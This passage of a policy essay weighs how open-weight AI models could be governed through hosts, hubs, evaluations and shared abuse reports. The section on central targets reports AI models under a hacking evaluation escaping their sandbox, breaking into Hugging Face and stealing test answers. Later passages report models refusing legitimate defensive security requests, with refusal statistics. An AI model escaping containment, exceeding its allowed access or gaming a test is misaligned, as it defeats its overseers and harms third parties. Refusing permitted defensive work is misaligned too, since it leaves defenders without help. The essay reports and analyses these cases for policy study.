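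The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes an incentive instead. Leading American labs want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, such as the theft or copying of their models. Under the proposal, a lab that used this "safe harbour" would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then plan around American releases and would have less reason to choose Qwen or DeepSeek.

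Under the central bargain, the lab and its evaluators would do the enforcing before release, the only stage when they can still keep a dangerous model private. Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks could all host the released models, but the bargain does not require them to monitor what customers do. The bargain's value for safety would therefore depend heavily on how strict the evaluators were. They would have to test a model with its safeguards removed, since somebody would soon remove them.

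A fixed schedule could also pressure evaluators to approve a model on time. The proposal would increase the number of capable models in circulation, including ones that labs would otherwise have kept closed. It would bind only labs that wanted the exemption. Moonshot has little use for protection from American antitrust law, so it could keep publishing new models without independent evaluation.

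## What are the costs of relying on intermediaries for safety?

Moonshot can publish a model without any American evaluator's approval, but most people who want to use it still need a hub or a host. This makes intermediaries attractive to governments that have no power over the developer. Relying on them has drawbacks, though. Hackers target them, their filters also block people who defend computer networks, and compliance is hardest for small firms. Strict rules in one country may also send users to hosts in another. Careful rules can reduce most of these drawbacks. It is harder to reconcile safety duties with policies that make open models easy to move between companies.

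### The case for using them

Governments would not have to build much, because Amazon and Google already link each request to an account, keep logs and can suspend customers. Governments would also have few companies to deal with: one main hub, two large app stores and a few dozen hosts on OpenRouter, compared with the 18 million people who use Hugging Face. A host can also drop a mistaken rule within a day, whereas a developer that publishes a dangerous model cannot recall it.

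A measure that some people can get round may still be worth having. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out when this is true of the safeguards in an open model, which a skilled user can remove. Leaving aside some smaller effects, they are worth having if:

Share of casual misuse deterred × harm from casual misuse > share of defensive work lost × value of defensive work

In Commey's example, safeguards deter 62% of misuse and prevent 13% of defensive work. With those values, the safeguards do more good than harm unless defenders' work with the model is worth almost five times the harm from casual misuse (0.62 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 4.8). The same comparison applies to a host's filter or a hub's deletions. Nobody has measured either percentage for them, but a modest obstacle would do more harm than good only if it deterred very little misuse or prevented a very large share of defensive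 work.

### A central point is also a target

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such tasks and ran them without the filters it uses for customers. The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through another server. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models found an unknown flaw in that server's software, reached the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test. They then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers.

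Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the break-in from the victim's side. The intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected login credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI identified them as its own five days later.

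Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, but an intruder who wanted to do damage might have tried. Because llama.cpp and many other programs download files directly from the hub, one altered model could have reached many computers.

Safety duties did not create this risk. Hugging Face attracted the intruder because of what it stored, and it would have stored the same things without those duties. Splitting it into ten hubs would limit the damage from a single break-in, but each hub would probably have fewer security staff. Hugging Face caught the intruder partly because it used AI to sort its security alerts, which a small site might not do.

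Safety duties could make data theft more harmful by leading companies to hold more sensitive information. A host that had to verify its customers and log their requests might end up with copies of their passports and a year of confidential work. Lawmakers could let the host keep only the result of an identity check and require it to delete ordinary requests after a few weeks, but police would then have less evidence if an attack came to light months later.

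Users could also protect themselves against altered files. If Hugging Face published the hash of every model on a separate system, a program could check each download against the published hash. An intruder would then have to break into both systems to alter a file unnoticed.

### When safeguards stop the defenders

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and find out what the intruder had done. It first tried leading commercial models from providers it did not name, but their safeguards blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours rather than the days Hugging Face says it would usually take, and no attack data or credentials left the company.

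As Commey points out, nobody compared the models on the same logs, so we can't tell from the incident how often commercial models fail defenders or how much GLM-5.2 itself contributed. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured refusals more broadly, using 2,390 requests that students had sent to AI models during a US competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to be useful as refusals. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8% of requests to help make a system more secure.

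The models were more likely to refuse students who said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the student's defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these explanations from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the explanations themselves caused at least part of the difference. Harder requests might also have been more likely to include them.

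The three models in the study date from 2024, so current ones may do better. But an attacker can also type "I'm on the defending team", and a model that sees only the conversation still cannot check whether that is true.

The best reply to this objection is that a host can verify a security company once, outside the conversation, and then relax its filters for that account. OpenAI has such a programme for cybersecurity and added Hugging Face to it after the break-in, but that was too late for the first days of the investigation, when Hugging Face needed it most.

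Commey suggests that hosts arrange emergency access for security teams in advance. Each authorisation would cover a single case, the team would work in an isolated system, and the host would keep secure logs and review them afterwards. The arrangement would also have to stay secure if credentials were stolen, as several were in the Hugging Face intrusion. Otherwise, an attacker who took over a defender's account could get the same unfiltered access.

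Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack, though it doesn't regard its experience as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. This advice works for a company with plenty of chips, but a hospital without them might have to use GLM-5.2 through a host. If the law made every host screen requests as strictly as the commercial providers did, the hospital would be refused there too. A broad duty on hosts would therefore make verified access for defenders more important.

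### Who pays, and who decides?

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter against broad restrictions on open models, had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. It argues that open weights increase competition and keep customers from depending on a single provider. It also warns that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves important technology in the hands of a few companies.

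The letter concerns restrictions on models, but a similar argument applies to duties on hosts. If only Amazon, Microsoft and Google could afford to comply, people would depend on three companies to host models that anyone may copy. All three signed the letter, as did Together AI and Fireworks, which are much smaller and would find new duties harder to meet.

Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and critics accused it of trying to protect its closed models from competition. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American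 businesses.

Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access and strengthen competition in at least some areas, but he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. He wants mandatory safety tests before release, but only for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

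This proposal puts the main duty on developers and would spare most start-ups and universities. It would still suit Anthropic, which already tests its models and could afford to comply. Kahn (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn counters that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

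Companies on both sides have commercial interests. Commey notes that a developer of closed models earns more when access stays restricted, even if the restriction doesn't improve safety. A company that benefits from wide adoption may release too much, because the harm from misuse falls on other people. Neither Anthropic's position nor that of Nvidia, which signed the letter, is good evidence of what would be best for the public.

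Evidence from other rules suggests that compliance costs are modest overall but fall unevenly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. One found that the law cut technology companies' profits by 2.1%. Another found that companies stored 26% less data, but their production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. The more robust finding was that small firms bore most of the burden and large ones gained from the resulting concentration.

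*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites research with higher estimates for the EU's AI Act, under which compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. These are upper estimates for developers, so they are of little use for estimating what a host would pay.

The unfinished US proposal to make cloud companies verify foreign customers is a closer comparison. The government estimated that it would affect up to 1,837 companies and cost them up to $170 million a year, or about $93,000 each on average, according to DataBreachToday. That average would equal about 18% of the yearly rent for the imaginary start-up that rents 24 chips to run K3, and about 0.01% of sales for a host with $1 billion in revenue.

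A small host would probably pay less than the average, because part of the cost depends on how many new customers it has to check. But other parts hardly change with size. The Federal Register (2024) estimate includes two weeks of a manager's time to design an identity programme, and more time each year to update it and certify it to the government.

The proposal included two ways to ease this burden. A company could adopt another provider's identity programme instead of designing its own. And according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, each programme only had to suit the provider's size, products and risks.

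Besides costing money, a safety duty can lead private companies to refuse lawful work. A host that is fined for every attack it misses, but not for turning away researchers, has a reason to reject anyone it has doubts about. Those researchers may have no practical way to object.

However, intermediaries already have this power without any new duty. Payment companies pushed Civitai to tighten its rules on lawful content, and Hugging Face did not explain why it deleted one version of GLM-5.3 and kept another. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it will take over such decisions.

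A well-written duty could limit this power by requiring a company to give reasons and hear appeals, much as the EU's Digital Services Act does for removed content. Campbell and colleagues also recommend measuring how often models refuse legitimate work. If hosts had to publish that figure alongside the misuse they caught, a regulator could see when a filter had become too strict.

### Would users move abroad?

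The letter's signatories warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. Customers can leave faster than developers, since anyone can open an account with a foreign host in minutes. A strict national rule might therefore delay law-abiding users more than the attackers it was meant to stop.

Commey's model examines this problem for a developer deciding whether to release weights. If the developer restricts access, skilled attackers and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute, such as a stolen copy or a comparable foreign model. The model assumes that each group has a constant rate of success, λ. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance of still waiting after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Commey's example rates are 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders:

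- Attackers wait 1.05 years on average and have a 39% chance of still waiting after one year.
- Defenders wait 1.43 years on average and have a 50% chance of still waiting after one year.

If the model is equally useful to defenders and attackers, releasing it adds more to what defenders can do after a year, because they are more likely to still lack a substitute. But this comparison leaves out casual attackers, who rarely have a substitute and so get almost the full benefit of a release.

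Commey then compares four policies, also accounting for casual misuse, the wider benefits of access, and the drawback of being unable to recall a model. The table shows how often each policy was best across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, first with a moderate range for each assumption and then with a wider one.

| Policy | Best with moderate ranges | Best with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Keep access under the developer's control | 18.3% | 32.3% |
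| Give selected defenders access first, then release the weights | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Release the weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Release the weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. They show how much the results depend on the amount of casual misuse. Controlled access was best in only 2.5% of the combinations with the least casual misuse, but in 38.2% of those with the most.

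A head start helps defenders only if they use it in time. With Commey's example rates, a year's head start gives selected defenders about a 70% chance of putting protection in place before attackers find a substitute. The chance is about 8% if the head start lasts twelve days, which is how long Moonshot kept K3.1 Pro on its own service.

The model also assumes that a substitute is either a full replacement or doesn't exist, and that the two groups' searches don't affect each other. But a leak or a new foreign model could supply both groups on the same day.

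A ban on hosting Chinese models would work much like withholding them. An American hospital would obey and look for a replacement, while a criminal group could switch to a foreign host the same day. A duty to screen customers would delay the hospital only until it passed the check. So the danger Commey identifies is a stronger argument against bans than against checks.

Some dangerous users would still use foreign hosts to avoid a check. A government could apply its rule to every host that serves customers in the country, wherever the host is based, but the rule would be hard to enforce against a company with no local staff or assets. Most of the leading nudification sites, for example, were still accessible when the EU's ban began.

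Agreement between countries would help more. Amodei says even safety testing would need to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they endanger China too. China already requires its public AI services to act against illegal use, so an agreement could start from duties already familiar to Chinese hosts. Determined groups could still use uncooperative hosts elsewhere, even if only a few remained.

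### Can models stay portable and rules enforceable?

Lee and colleagues found that llama.cpp had come to depend heavily on Hugging Face, and they want governments to protect the software that lets people run models themselves. They recommend public funding, research into which file formats and suppliers this software relies on, and a requirement that models be compatible with it. Such a rule could, for instance, require a developer to publish its model in a form that doesn't depend on a particular company's tools.

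These measures would protect users if Nvidia bought Hugging Face and then favoured its own chips. They would also help someone whose model Hugging Face had deleted, since other hubs and programs would work just as well. But because they are meant to make every intermediary easy to avoid, they would weaken safety rules that rely on intermediaries.

Tools that make open-weight models easier to run would reduce safety more for some model sizes than for others. People can already copy a small model and run it at home, so there is little control left for better tools to remove. The obstacle to running K3 is the hardware, and a common file format wouldn't lower the price of the twenty H100s it needs. The conflict between ease of use and safety is greatest for models in between, such as GLM-5.3-Flash, because easier software could let many more people run them without a host.

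For models that do need a host, a government can let customers switch freely and still enforce safety rules if every host has the same basic duty. A customer unhappy with Amazon's prices can move to Together AI, but an attacker who moves there faces the same check. Switching then weakens the rule much less, though a persistent attacker can still try several hosts in case one makes a mistake.

Shared abuse reports would partly solve that problem. In the earlier example, where each host blocked 70% of harmful attempts, someone refused by one host had a 94% chance of getting through by trying eight more. If the first host suspends this person and tells the others, and identity checks recognise a suspended customer four times out of five, each of the other eight hosts lets the person through only 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3). The chance of getting through at one or more of them then falls to 39%,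 or to 19% if a false identity that fails at one host fails at all of them.

Sharing suspensions among hosts would not stop a group that rents bare chips and runs the model itself. It would also make mistakes more harmful, because a wrongly suspended researcher could lose access to every host at once. Hosts should let suspended customers appeal, as operators of early email blocklists did in public. They should share a suspension only if it was for serious misuse and a person has reviewed it.

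Duties that grow with a company's size would protect competition, but exempting the smallest hosts entirely could undermine the rule, because a single exempt host with 24 chips could serve K3 to people whom every other host had refused. It would be safer to base the minimum duty on what the model can do. Any host offering a model capable of serious hacking would have to verify its customers and tell other hosts which ones it had suspended, while hosts with only weaker models would be exempt. Large companies could have further duties, such as outside audits and regular reports.

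The smallest hosts of capable models could use a shared verification service, much as the US proposal would have let them adopt another company's programme. This would cut their costs and help them compete with Amazon. But the service would become another central target, and a single flaw in it could let an attacker into every host that relied on it.

No such design works for a model that runs on a laptop. To enforce a rule there, a government would have to stop people from freely copying files or changing their own software, which would remove most of what makes an open model useful. Public funding for llama.cpp would make these models somewhat easier to misuse, but it would also give a small company that can't afford GLM-5.2's hardware a better chance of having a working model of its own when someone breaks into its network.
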